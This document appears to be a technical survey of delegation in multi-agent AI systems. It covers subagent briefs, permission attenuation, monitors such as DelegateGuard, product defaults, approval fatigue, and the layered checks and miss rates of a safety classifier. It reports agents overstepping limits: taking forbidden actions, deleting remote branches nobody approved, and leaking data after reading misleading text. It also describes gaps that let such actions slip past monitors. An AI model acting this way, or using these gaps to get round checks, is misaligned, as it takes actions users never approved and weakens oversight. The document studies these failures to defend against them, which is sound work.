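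### Free text or a typed contract?

A parent can brief a subagent in ordinary prose or with a typed contract, a form with fixed fields that each accept a certain kind of value. Using a form mostly changes the kind of errors agents make rather than removing them. In *CypherMAS* (2026), agents had to forward coded messages to whichever agent could decode them. Agents using a form could fill it in wrongly, while the problems with free text came from how the sender worded the request and how the receiver interpreted it.

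*MAS-PromptBench* (2026) compared three message formats. Automatically tuning the agents' prompts raised scores by 1.6 points with free text, 2.4 with loosely structured messages and 4.3 with strict forms. Systems with stricter messages were therefore easier to improve, but the gains don't show that these systems performed better before tuning. *MAS-PromptBench* also notes that strict forms leave less room for task-specific details.

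The best argument for fixed fields is that they help preserve limits when a handoff is shortened. When Sun and colleagues had a model shorten a handoff but keep its fields, the blocker was no longer presented as binding in 27.8% of cases, and no agent took a forbidden action. When the model compressed the handoff over several steps without having to keep the fields, the blocker was no longer presented as binding in 97.2% of cases, and agents took a forbidden action in 31.9%. The two procedures also differed in other ways, so the fields may not explain the whole improvement.

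Another experiment tested which field matters most. Without repair, agents took forbidden actions in 81.2% of runs. Adding only the missing prerequisite, such as an approval nobody had given, lowered the rate to 73.4%. Adding only an explicit label that the action must stop lowered it to zero. A parent should therefore write "do not send this until security approves it", because "security approval is pending" may not stop the subagent.

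*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes much stricter contracts, which pair each requirement with a formal way to verify it and automatic penalties for a breach. That may suit agents from different companies that trade with each other, but it is excessive for most subagents. It seems best to use fixed fields for limits, tools, budgets and stopping conditions, and prose for the purpose and background. AOrchestra is already close to this, with prose for the instruction and context, and set choices for the tools and model.

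### What a good brief contains

For the failing parser tests described at the start, a good brief might read:

> Run the parser's test suite and list every test that fails. I need this to decide whether the bug is in read_token or read_block. The user and I have ruled out the other functions. I suspect read_token but haven't confirmed it. The user said, "Don't install anything without asking me." If a package is missing, stop and tell me which one. Quote the error messages exactly, and list any tests that didn't run.

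This takes about 100 tokens and contains six elements, some with much better evidence than others.

Strong evidence supports telling the subagent the goal clearly. In *AM-Bench*, a missing or ambiguous goal lowered the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. The goal should also name the exact thing to act on. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a test on server and deployment tasks, agents that went ahead chose the wrong target 9.6% of the time when the instruction identified the target clearly and 75.1% of the time when the instruction was vaguest about it. They were hardly more careful when a mistake could do more damage. Both benchmarks tested agents on instructions from users, but a subagent depends on its brief in the same way.

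The main support for stating the purpose is advice from practitioners, including Lan and colleagues. None of these studies tested the same briefs with and without a stated purpose. But stating the purpose takes one sentence, and it helps the subagent judge which unexpected findings are worth reporting.

Limits are the most dangerous thing to leave out, because the work still looks finished. When *AM-Bench* removed or blurred them, task completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the limits fell by 73.0 points. Quoting the user is a sensible precaution, since a paraphrase can turn a requirement into a preference. In the branch-deletion example, a quotation would have kept both the condition about the remote and the vague word "old".

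Telling the subagent known facts saves it from searching for them again, as the 66,600 extra tokens in *AM-Bench* suggest. The parent should also say which of its claims are guesses. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that models sometimes add unsupported information to the queries they delegate, much as AOrchestra's parent did with the catalogue numbers. The models also packed several subtasks into one query, which made the subagent's job harder.

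The advice to tell the subagent what evidence to return comes mostly from practitioners. Anthropic recommends specifying the objective, the output format, the tools and sources to use, and the boundaries of the task. SearchSwarm's rules require sources for every important claim, but the paper doesn't test that requirement separately.

Finally, the brief should explain when to stop and ask. The experiment by Feng and colleagues supports giving subagents a way to do this, at least for obstacles they can recognise. *ScopeAct* (2026), a system for operating phone apps, also returns control to the supervising agent after 12 actions, even if the subagent has noticed nothing wrong. A parent can combine the two approaches by naming the situations it can foresee, such as a missing package, and setting an action limit for those it can't.

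## What should a subagent be allowed to do?

A subagent should have only the permissions its subtask needs, and never more than its parent has. The harness should enforce these limits so that they hold even when the brief is wrong. In the branch-deletion example, the brief left out the user's condition about the remote. If the subagent had been able to delete branches only on the user's machine, the nine remote deletions would have failed, and the parent would have had a reason to reread the user's request.

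### Inheritance and attenuation

An agent's permission scope is the set of tools, data and actions it may use. Under inheritance, a subagent gets its parent's whole scope. Under attenuation, the scope can shrink with each delegation but never grow, so the parent can limit the subagent to what its subtask requires.

Letting a subagent inherit its parent's permissions is convenient because nobody has to predict what it will need. Inheritance also suits a fork, which continues the parent's own work. But it means a subagent that only has to look something up can also push code or send email if its parent can.

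Security engineers have long advised giving every program only the access its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle of least privilege in 1975. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) apply it to agents, arguing that an agent's authority should come from an explicit delegation, have limits that carry down the chain of delegation, and leave a trail that an auditor can follow.

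Broad access also creates what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A subagent with all of its parent's access can act on a badly worded brief, or on misleading text in a file, and do something nobody wanted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for checking whether the right person authorised the particular action, not just whether the agent holds a valid credential.

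### The delegation rule

Suppose a parent may perform the actions *A* on the data *D* until time *T*, and has a budget *R* left. It wants to run *n* subagents at once. Subagent *i* would get the actions *A*ᵢ, the data *D*ᵢ, the budget *b*ᵢ and the expiry time *t*ᵢ. The harness should allow this only if:

- *A*ᵢ ⊆ *A* (every action the subagent may take is one the parent may take);
- *D*ᵢ ⊆ *D* (the same for data);
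- *t*ᵢ ≤ *T* (the subagent's permissions end no later than the parent's);
- *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *R* (together, the subagents can spend no more than the parent has left).

If every delegation follows this rule, each subagent's scope lies inside the one above it, so no subagent at any depth can exceed what the user granted the main agent. Sharma and Shah (2026) propose much the same limits on scope and expiry in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, but they haven't tested them.

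The rule limits a subagent's permissions to those of its parent, but it doesn't guarantee least privilege. A subagent that needs almost none of its parent's permissions can have all of them and still satisfy the conditions on actions and data, so somebody has to choose a smaller scope.

Budgets need a different condition because agents use them up. Two subagents can both have permission to read a file, but they can't both use the same 50 model calls. If each of the 84 subagents in the earlier three-level example gets a fresh allowance of 100 calls, they can make 8,400 calls between them. If each parent has to lend calls from its own allowance, the total can't exceed what the main agent started with.

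*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that lends budgets in this way. The harness is written in Lean, a programming language in which developers can also write proofs for a computer to check. Before a subagent starts, the harness compares its requested permissions and budget with the parent's. It refuses any request that exceeds the parent's, rather than trimming it. This seems right, since a trimmed request would leave the subagent without something its parent thought it had.

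The proofs needed exceptions. In L3M, a child automatically gets access to its parent's own branches, which the parent's written grant doesn't list, so the simple rule is false one level down. Eisenach and colleagues instead proved a version that adds those branches at each step. Their budget proof covers one batch of loans at a time, not a whole run with later loans and returns. Neither proof limits what a human may grant later.

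### A worked example

Suppose the user fixing the parser has given the main agent permission to read and edit the repository, run its tests and fetch pages from one library's website until 17:00. It may make 200 model calls and has used 50, so it has 150 left. It asks for three subagents:

| Subagent | Scope | Expiry | Calls requested | Decision | Parent has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test runner | Read the repository, run the tests | 16:00 | 60 | Granted | 90 |
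| Documentation reader | Fetch pages from the library's website | 16:00 | 50 | Granted | 40 |
| Editor | Edit two source files, run the tests | 16:30 | 60 | Refused | 40 |

The editor's permissions and expiry are fine, but it requests 60 calls when the parent has only 40 left to lend. If the harness had checked each request separately against the original 150, it would have approved all three, for a total of 170 calls.

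The parent can ask again for 40 calls, or it can wait. If the test runner finishes after 25 calls, the other 35 return to the parent, which then has 75. It can now lend the editor 60 and keep 15.

The rule also applies when a subagent launches its own subagents. If the test runner finds that a package is missing, it can't launch a subagent to install it, because it doesn't have permission to install packages and so can't grant that permission. It has to return to the parent, as instructed in the brief.

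### DelegateGuard: checking purpose, data and destination

A list of permitted tools is often too coarse, because an agent that may send email can use the same tool to send the right summary to the right person or a confidential file to a stranger. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed check, done by ordinary software outside the model. This monitor checks every tool call that moves data, every message between agents, every write to shared memory and every new delegation.

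Their main example is an agent that summarises a confidential contract and delegates the formatting. The two agents hold these grants:

| Condition | Main agent | Formatter | Rule for delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary | The same purpose or a part of it |
| Labels on the data | Confidential contract text | Confidential contract text | No new labels |
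| Operations | Read, transform, send, delegate | Transform, send | No new operations |
| Destinations | The reply to the user, an internal destination | The reply to the user | No new destinations |
| Depth | May delegate further | Fewer levels left than the main agent | Must be smaller |

A label is a mark, such as "confidential", that the data's source attaches so that the monitor doesn't have to interpret the text. If the main agent tries to give the formatter an outside web address as a destination, the monitor refuses the delegation before the formatter starts. When the formatter later acts, the monitor checks that the formatter holds the grant, that the purpose, labels, operation and destination fall within it, and that nobody has cancelled that grant or any grant above it.

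Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor on five office workflows, using misleading text to push the agents towards actions outside their grants. In a scripted test, the monitor blocked all 45 forbidden actions and allowed all 45 legitimate ones. Any monitor that correctly applies these rules would pass, so the result only shows that the software works as designed.

A more informative test used a live model, Qwen2.5-7B. The monitor reduced data leaks from 38 of 45 runs to nine, and the agents completed all 45 ordinary tasks with it running. Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, so we can't infer from the 38 leaks how often current models would misbehave, but the monitor's decisions don't depend on the model.

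All nine remaining leaks were in code review, where the subagent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can prevent such leaks, because these monitors decide whether to allow an action based on its agent, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, without reading the content. A harmless comment and one that contains a secret can match on all of these, so if the monitor allows one, it must allow the other.

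A filter that checks the content could detect the difference. But the tested filter blocked any message containing protected text, so it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks, which involved giving protected text to someone entitled to it.

In one set of 26 attempts, a simple list of approved destinations and DelegateGuard each allowed three leaks. DelegateGuard's extra conditions mattered in ten other cases, where it blocked actions that the list allowed. In five of these, a subagent tried to act after somebody had cancelled the main task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to an approved destination.

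These results depend on the original grant being right. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one convenient outside destination to the grant, 30 of the 45 forbidden actions succeeded. When they left out permission to send, the monitor blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. Other mistakes, such as granting an operation that nobody used, made no difference. In the prototype, the grants come from templates written for each workflow, so the tests don't show whether anyone could write a good grant for an unfamiliar task.

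### Identity and delegation tokens

The harness can restrict a tool before the subagent calls it, but an outside service, such as a calendar or a code host, receives only a credential. If every subagent uses the user's own credential, the service can't distinguish the agents from one another or from the user, and it will let each of them do anything the user could. Ibrahim and Li therefore want each agent to have its own identity and to act only under a delegation from a user.

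Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. The user approves a list of permissions, and the application receives a token that records them. Ibrahim and Li think OAuth is a poor fit for chains of agents. A token's contents are fixed when it is issued, but agents can come up with actions that nobody listed. If a coding agent passes part of its work to a ticketing agent, the system also needs nested tokens to show who is acting for whom.

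An alternative is to store delegations in a central record and check them at each request. A delegation can then carry conditions, such as expiring after ten seconds or working only inside the company's network. A central record also makes delegations easier to change or withdraw, but every service has to consult it.

A macaroon, a kind of token that Google researchers described in 2014, lets its holder add restrictions before passing it on. A parent could add "read only, until 16:00" to its own token and give the result to a subagent, which couldn't remove the restrictions. The service itself would enforce them, though the parent would still have to choose the right ones.

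### Learning which permissions to grant

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) tries to train parent models to write an instruction for each subtask and list the files and tools the subagent may use. Ordinary training data doesn't teach this well, because a record of a successful run shows which files a subagent opened but not which ones it needed.

Written procedures are more useful because they often state what each step requires. *From Procedures to Permissions* takes them from skills written for agents. The training data came from four steps:

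1. A model, GLM-5.2, read a skill and invented a realistic task that required it. It also wrote a procedure of 5 to 12 steps, listing the smallest set of files and tools for each step that a subagent would do.
2. A teacher agent carried out the task with the procedure in view. In about half the tasks, some files were off limits to the teacher, so it had to launch a subagent with access to them.
3. A judge model checked the result, and the researchers kept 2,871 of 4,413 runs.
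4. The researchers removed the procedures and fine-tuned two Qwen models on the remaining records, so the models had to infer the right permissions from the task itself.

The ClawArena-Team benchmark tests models on tasks in which a main agent creates subagents and assigns their tools and files. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the subagent needed.

| Model | Tool precision | File precision | Tasks completed |
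|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before | 59.9% | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after | 73.3% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before | 48.1% | 21.7% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after | 57.3% | 43.9% | 45.0% |

In one task, the main agent had to decide whether satellite images supported a reported boundary change. The untrained model gave its image analyst the whole image folder and three tools for reading and searching. The trained model gave its analyst two images, one metadata file and the reading tool. The trained model completed all five rounds, while the untrained model completed four.

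Precision measures over-granting but not under-granting. If a subagent needs four files and gets only one of them, precision is 100%, although the subagent probably can't do its job. Recall, the share of needed permissions that the parent granted, would be 25%. *From Procedures to Permissions* doesn't report recall, so under-granting shows up only when a task fails. Completion rates rose, which suggests that the models didn't gain precision by withholding permissions their subagents needed. But the training also taught the models how to do the work, which could have hidden some harm from missing permissions.

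In tests on AuthBench, a 2026 benchmark cited in *From Procedures to Permissions*, coding agents often left out permissions they needed and granted ones they didn't.

The written procedures account for most of the improvement in file permissions. When the teacher worked without them, the larger model's file precision reached only 38.3%, barely above where it started. Training on two other collections of agent data lowered precision to 22.4% and 24.1%, so models don't learn to limit access just by practising tool use or collaboration.

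One weakness is that GLM-5.2's output determined what counted as the smallest set of permissions. The judge checked whether agents respected the limits, but not whether the limits were as narrow as possible. Even after training, about 40% of the larger model's file grants were unnecessary. A harness could use such a model to propose a subagent's permissions, but the harness should still enforce the maximum permissions itself.

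### Claude Code, Codex and Hermes

| Product | What a subagent gets by default | Can it get less than its parent? | Can it get more? | Limit on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The main conversation's tools, minus a few | Yes, through tool lists | Yes, through its definition | Optional step cap for each subagent |
| Codex | The parent's sandbox and settings | Yes, unless live settings override it | Yes, extra servers through its definition | Optional token ceiling for all subagents together |
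| Hermes | The parent's toolsets, minus a few | Only by fixed removals | No | Step cap for each subagent |

Claude Code has good controls for narrowing a subagent's scope, but the user has to set them. The user can list the tools a subagent may use, or the tools to remove, in its definition. However, a subagent without the file-editing tools can still change files if it has shell access. The user can also give a subagent its own copy of the repository, which protects the main copy from its edits.

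Permission modes, which determine when Claude Code asks for approval, are a less reliable way to restrict a subagent. Anthropic explained in July 2026 that if the parent accepts file edits automatically or skips permission prompts, its mode overrides the one in the subagent's definition. A user who defined a cautious subagent for a risky job would then get a permissive one. Tool lists are safer because they are set separately from the permission mode.

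A Claude Code subagent can also have broader permissions or more tools than its parent. When the parent is in the default permission mode, a subagent's definition can select a more permissive one. The definition can also connect the subagent to an MCP server that the main conversation lacks. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of giving agents outside tools, such as control of a web browser. Anthropic presents connecting a server only to the subagent as a way to save context, since the tool descriptions stay out of the parent's context.

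Strictly, this breaks the delegation rule, because the parent can't use the browser directly but can ask the subagent to use it. This is reasonable if the user wrote the definition, because the extra permission then comes from the user and not from the parent. But teams often share definitions through a repository, and a user may run one without reading it. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem, because subagents that come with plugins can't set their own servers or permission mode. An organisation's restrictions on servers also apply to every subagent.

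Codex is closer to plain inheritance. OpenAI says that subagents inherit the current sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach. A subagent's definition can make it read-only, but when Codex launches the subagent, it reapplies any sandbox and approval choices the user has made during the session, even if they conflict with the definition. If the user has switched off the sandbox and approvals, a reviewer defined as read-only loses that restriction. The same behaviour helps a user who tightens the settings during a session, because new subagents get the tighter settings too.

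Codex subagent definitions can also include their own MCP servers, so a subagent can have tools that its parent lacks. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer option, still in beta, that combines rules for files and network addresses in a named profile. Profiles can define a narrower scope, but somebody still has to choose the one that fits the task.

On budgets, Codex comes closest to the rule. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setting that caps the tokens used by all subagents together. When they reach the cap, the parent has to work with whatever they have finished. But one wasteful subagent can use up the tokens the others need. Lending each subagent a fixed amount prevents that.

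Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, follows the ceiling on tools most strictly. According to Nous Research's *Delegation & Parallel Work*, a subagent inherits its parent's toolsets, and the delegation tool has no field for choosing others, so the model can't give a subagent any tool the parent lacks. Hermes also removes a few tools from every subagent, including the ones for asking the user questions, writing to memory and sending messages.

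But the parent can't narrow the scope any further through that tool, so a subagent that only needs to read a web page may also get a terminal. Nous Research tells users that, before the conversation starts, they should give the parent every tool that a delegated task will need. If one subtask out of ten needs the web, the parent must have web access, and the other nine subagents will get it too. By default, Hermes also runs up to ten subagents at once, each with its own budget of 250 steps, so one batch can take up to 2,500 steps.

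None of the three products combines a firm limit on a subagent's permissions with a scope chosen for each subtask. For now, users can get closest by defining a few narrowly scoped subagents in advance and limiting the main session's permissions.

### Objections to narrow scopes

Narrow scopes can make agents less capable. Eisenach and colleagues measured this on 37 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. Agents in L3M solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once when they had a shell, but 27.0% when they had no shell and could use only tools whose effects L3M could undo or limit in advance. The number of successful attempts fell from 34 to 18. Claude Code solved 59.5% with its permission checks switched off, but L3M was untuned, so we can't attribute that gap to permissions.

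How much a restriction harms a subagent's work depends on what it removes. A shell is useful for almost any command-line task, so removing it does a lot of harm. In the satellite task, the analyst lost access only to files it didn't need. A parent should be quicker to limit data, destinations and irreversible actions than to remove a general tool that the work depends on.

It is also hard to know in advance what a subagent will need, particularly in debugging, where finding the relevant files is part of the job. One answer is to split the work, as in an OpenAI example where a read-only subagent traces the code behind a fault, another reproduces the fault in a browser, and a third fixes it. By the time the third subagent starts, the parent knows which files that subagent has to edit.

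Another answer is to give the subagent few permissions at first and let it ask for more, which the parent can grant if it has them itself. Such requests take time, and if they all reach the user, people may start approving them without reading. The harness also has to return a reason when it refuses an action, or the subagent may not know what to ask for. Even a clear reason doesn't always help, since in one of DelegateGuard's tests the model received an explanation and then tried the same forbidden action again.

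A more basic objection is that permissions describe actions, not reasons. In the branch example, a rule could allow the subagent to delete test branches with no commits in the past 90 days. The colleague's unfinished work was on such a branch, so the rule would have allowed the subagent to delete it. DelegateGuard records a purpose, but only as a label in a hierarchy. It can check that "format the summary" falls under "summarise the contract", but not that a particular action helps to format the summary.

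Permission checks also usually cover one action at a time, so a subagent that is allowed to look up any single customer could look up all of them and assemble the whole database. Surapani and colleagues name limiting this kind of accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. A budget that caps the number of lookups helps a little, but one large enough for legitimate work may still allow harm.

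Finally, a parent can reveal restricted data in its messages to subagents. Suppose a subagent can't open a salary file, but the parent quotes the file in the brief. The subagent now has the salaries and can send them anywhere its own scope allows, even though no file permission was broken. The same can happen when a subagent includes private data in its report and the parent repeats it to other subagents.

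DelegateGuard covers messages between agents as well as files, so in principle the "confidential" label would stay with the quoted salaries. But the prototype assumes that labels survive when a model rewrites the data. If the parent writes only that "two people on the team earn far more than the rest", it's unclear whether that sentence should carry the label.

Eisenach and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the message instead. An agent that has the private source code but no network access sends a question of fixed length to a second agent, which has network access but no source code. If the question is *k* bytes long, at most 8*k* bits of the private data can get out, however many pages the second agent fetches. This holds only if the agents share no other channel, including the timing and number of their messages. L3M doesn't yet enforce such a limit. The limit is also loose, since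 a 200-byte question could carry 1,600 bits, enough for a password.

When the parent needs only a simple answer, it can limit the subagent much more tightly. Eisenach and colleagues describe a subagent that reads untrusted web pages without access to the project or the network. A program gives it the page and one question, such as whether a bug report describes a fault in the parser, and passes only "yes", "no" or "unclear" back to the parent. A misleading page could still produce the wrong answer, but it couldn't make the subagent edit a file or put instructions into the parent's context.

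## Who can approve a subagent's actions, and what can an automatic check catch?

Approval for a subagent's actions must come from the user, or from a rule or automatic check the user accepted in advance. The parent can assign work, but it can't approve actions on the user's behalf. This is hard to enforce because the parent's brief appears in the subagent's context where the user's request would appear in the main agent's.

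In the branch-deletion example, a reviewer who saw only the subagent's context would find an instruction to delete old test branches and a subagent following it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes the same problem. The parent's instruction appears as the user message in the subagent's context, so a task the user never asked for looks authorised.

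### Whose instructions count

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, defines principals as the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to, who are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. When Claude launches subagents, it acts as a business or user towards each of them. Claude should treat what they send back like a search result or a document, and any instructions in it as information.

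A subagent should therefore normally follow its brief, but the parent doesn't have to follow instructions in the subagent's report. If the report ends with "now push the changes", the parent has learned only that the subagent thinks the changes are ready.

The constitution's passage on subagents doesn't specify how much of the user's authority a parent can pass on. But the constitution does bar a business from giving its users more trust than the business itself has, which is much like attenuation. It also asks Claude to be warier of unverified claims of authority that would loosen its behaviour than of those that would make it more cautious. The same approach makes sense for briefs. A subagent can accept "the user doesn't want anything installed", because if the parent got that wrong, the result would be a delay, but it should be more careful with "the user has approved the installation".

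OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which gives every instruction an authority level that the model uses to resolve conflicts, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The document names OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions. A parent agent's brief comes from none of these, so its authority presumably derives from the user's request. OpenAI also expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world, which is good advice for a subagent with a brief that lacks detail.

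In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledged that the company's production models didn't yet fully reflect it. Even a perfectly obedient subagent would carry out a brief that no longer matched the user's request, so the harness needs another way to determine what the user approved.

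### How approval requests reach a person

The simplest way to decide whether a subagent may take an action is to ask the user. In Claude Code, as Anthropic described it in July 2026, a background subagent's permission prompt appears in the user's main session with the subagent's name on it. The user can approve the action, or refuse it without stopping the subagent. Before version 2.1.186, Claude Code automatically refused any action by a background subagent that would have needed a prompt.

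Codex also labels each request with the thread it came from, and users can open that thread before they answer. This is useful because the command alone often doesn't show why the subagent wants to run it. The user in the branch example would recognise a remote deletion as something they wanted to hear about. But if a subagent asks to install a package, the user can't tell from the subagent's name and the command whether it needs the package or has misunderstood the task.

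Sometimes nobody is there to answer an approval request, such as when an agent runs overnight in an automated job. In Codex, the action then fails and the parent workflow receives the error. Claude Code does much the same in non-interactive runs in manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule or a program supplied by the developer approves it. Refusing seems right, even though it can slow the work down, because approving unanswered requests would give the weakest limits to the runs that nobody is watching.

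Claude Code also doesn't let an agent's message count as the user's approval of a pending prompt or change a subagent's permission settings. A subagent treats messages from its parent as ordinary direction, including corrections halfway through a task. For example, if a subagent is waiting for permission to install a package, the parent can tell it to try something else but can't grant the permission.

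### Approval fatigue

People who see too many prompts may stop reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they don't approve everything, though plans also give them more to disagree with.

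An experiment in the August post gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

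The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may well be more careful with their own code. But the low stakes can't easily explain the decline during a session, because they were just as low at the start.

Subagents probably make approval fatigue worse, because several can run at once, they all send their approval prompts to one session, and the user hasn't been following their work. Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that about a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

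Asking people fewer, more carefully chosen questions would be better. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes customers who leave most decisions to the automatic check but keep some for themselves. One engineer checks every call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure, and a manager at another company doesn't let the check approve messages to other people. These are success stories on the vendor's own blog, but the division of labour is sensible.

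The harness could also show the user the subagent's brief and ask for approval once, before the work starts. In the branch example, the user would have seen the invented 90-day limit and could have noticed that the condition about confirmation was missing. A later prompt to approve a single deletion command shows neither. This design is untested, and users might start to skim briefs too.

### How auto mode decides

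Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that decides whether an action may run. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. By November it was the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

The harness first applies the user's rules, then allows most read-only actions and most edits inside the working directory. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and subagent launches. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to bypass this review, such as one that allows every Python command or every subagent launch.

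The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's CLAUDE.md files. The harness removes the agent's own explanations, because the agent might persuade the classifier that the user had implicitly approved something. It also removes tool results, because they are the main source of prompt injection (text in a file, web page or tool result that an agent mistakes for an instruction).

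When Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs, the classifier caught fewer overreaching actions if it also received the explanations and tool results. It missed the fewest when it received only tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The classifier therefore relies heavily on the user's messages as evidence of what the user wants, and a subagent's context contains the parent's brief instead of those messages.

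### Three checks on a subagent

Auto mode deals with this by checking a subagent's work at three points, which Anthropic described in November 2026 as follows.

| When | What the classifier reviews | If it objects | If it gives no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the subagent starts | The brief | The subagent doesn't start | The subagent doesn't start |
| While the subagent works | Each action that needs review | The action doesn't run | The action doesn't run |
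| When the subagent finishes | Its actions and its report | The parent gets the report with a security warning | The parent gets the report, usually with a note to verify the work |

The classifier checks the brief at delegation because at that point it can still compare the brief with the user's own messages and recognise that the parent chose to launch the subagent. Once the subagent has started, the brief looks like a user's request.

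Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes a case that shows why the timing matters. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent found remote branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic says auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user might have meant only local branches. But if the agent had delegated the job with the brief from the invented example, which set a 90-day limit, the user's vague request would have become a precise instruction from the parent. A classifier given only the subagent's context would then have much less reason to block the deletion.

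The check at delegation might still miss the error in that example, because it is designed to stop tasks that look dangerous, and this brief looks like a reasonable version of the request. To catch the error, the classifier would have to detect that a sentence is missing from the brief.

Auto mode applies limits that a user states in conversation. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow, until the user lifts the limit. The agent can't lift it by deciding that the user's condition has been met. The classifier rereads these limits in the transcript each time because the harness doesn't store them as rules, so a limit can disappear when the harness summarises an old conversation. For the same reason, a limit that the user gave only to the parent presumably won't apply to the subagent's actions unless the brief repeats it.

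The checks on individual actions provide some backup because they apply the parent's block and allow rules to the subagent and ignore any more permissive mode in the subagent's definition. One default rule blocks the deletion of certain resources that Claude didn't create in the session and the user didn't name. Whether this rule would protect the nine remote branches probably depends on whether the classifier treats the brief's phrase "all test branches" as naming them.

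A user who wants to be sure shouldn't depend on the classifier's interpretation. Auto mode still shows a prompt when an action matches a rule that requires one. Git deletes remote branches through its push command, so a rule requiring a prompt for every push would normally have stopped the subagent before the first remote deletion. Such rules match the text of the command, so they can miss a command written in an unusual way, but they don't depend on what the parent included in the brief.

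In version 2.1.222 and later, the classifier also reviews messages between agents before the harness delivers them. Without this review, a parent could pass the check at delegation with a harmless brief and then send the subagent a risky task that the check did not cover.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. In March, a run with nobody to ask ended at that point, but by November such runs continued without the blocked action. The change keeps a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also removes a useful stop on an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't.

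The return check covers the risk that a subagent starts with a good brief and then reads something misleading that changes its behaviour. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its whole history of actions and its final report. It can detect a pattern in the history that looked harmless one action at a time, but only after the actions have happened.

### How much the classifier misses

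Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026. Auto mode's classifier first runs a fast filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower review that uses reasoning to check whatever the filter flagged.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
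| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms, but it also lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. With the second stage, 0.4% of calls are falsely blocked, so a session with 200 tool calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰), assuming false blocks are independent. Without it, the rate is 8.5%, and the same session would have about 17 false blocks. Users would probably switch auto mode off.

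The 17% represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. It leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

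This weakness is particularly worrying for subagents because a brief consists largely of direct instructions, so it contains plenty of text that looks like consent. The classifier may well miss more overreach inside subagents than in the main conversation, but the published figures can't confirm this because they cover the whole pipeline and don't separate subagents' actions from the main agent's. They also don't show how often the check at delegation stops a bad brief, or how often the return check detects a problem.

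The newer results from August have the same gap, although they are mostly encouraging for auto mode overall. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

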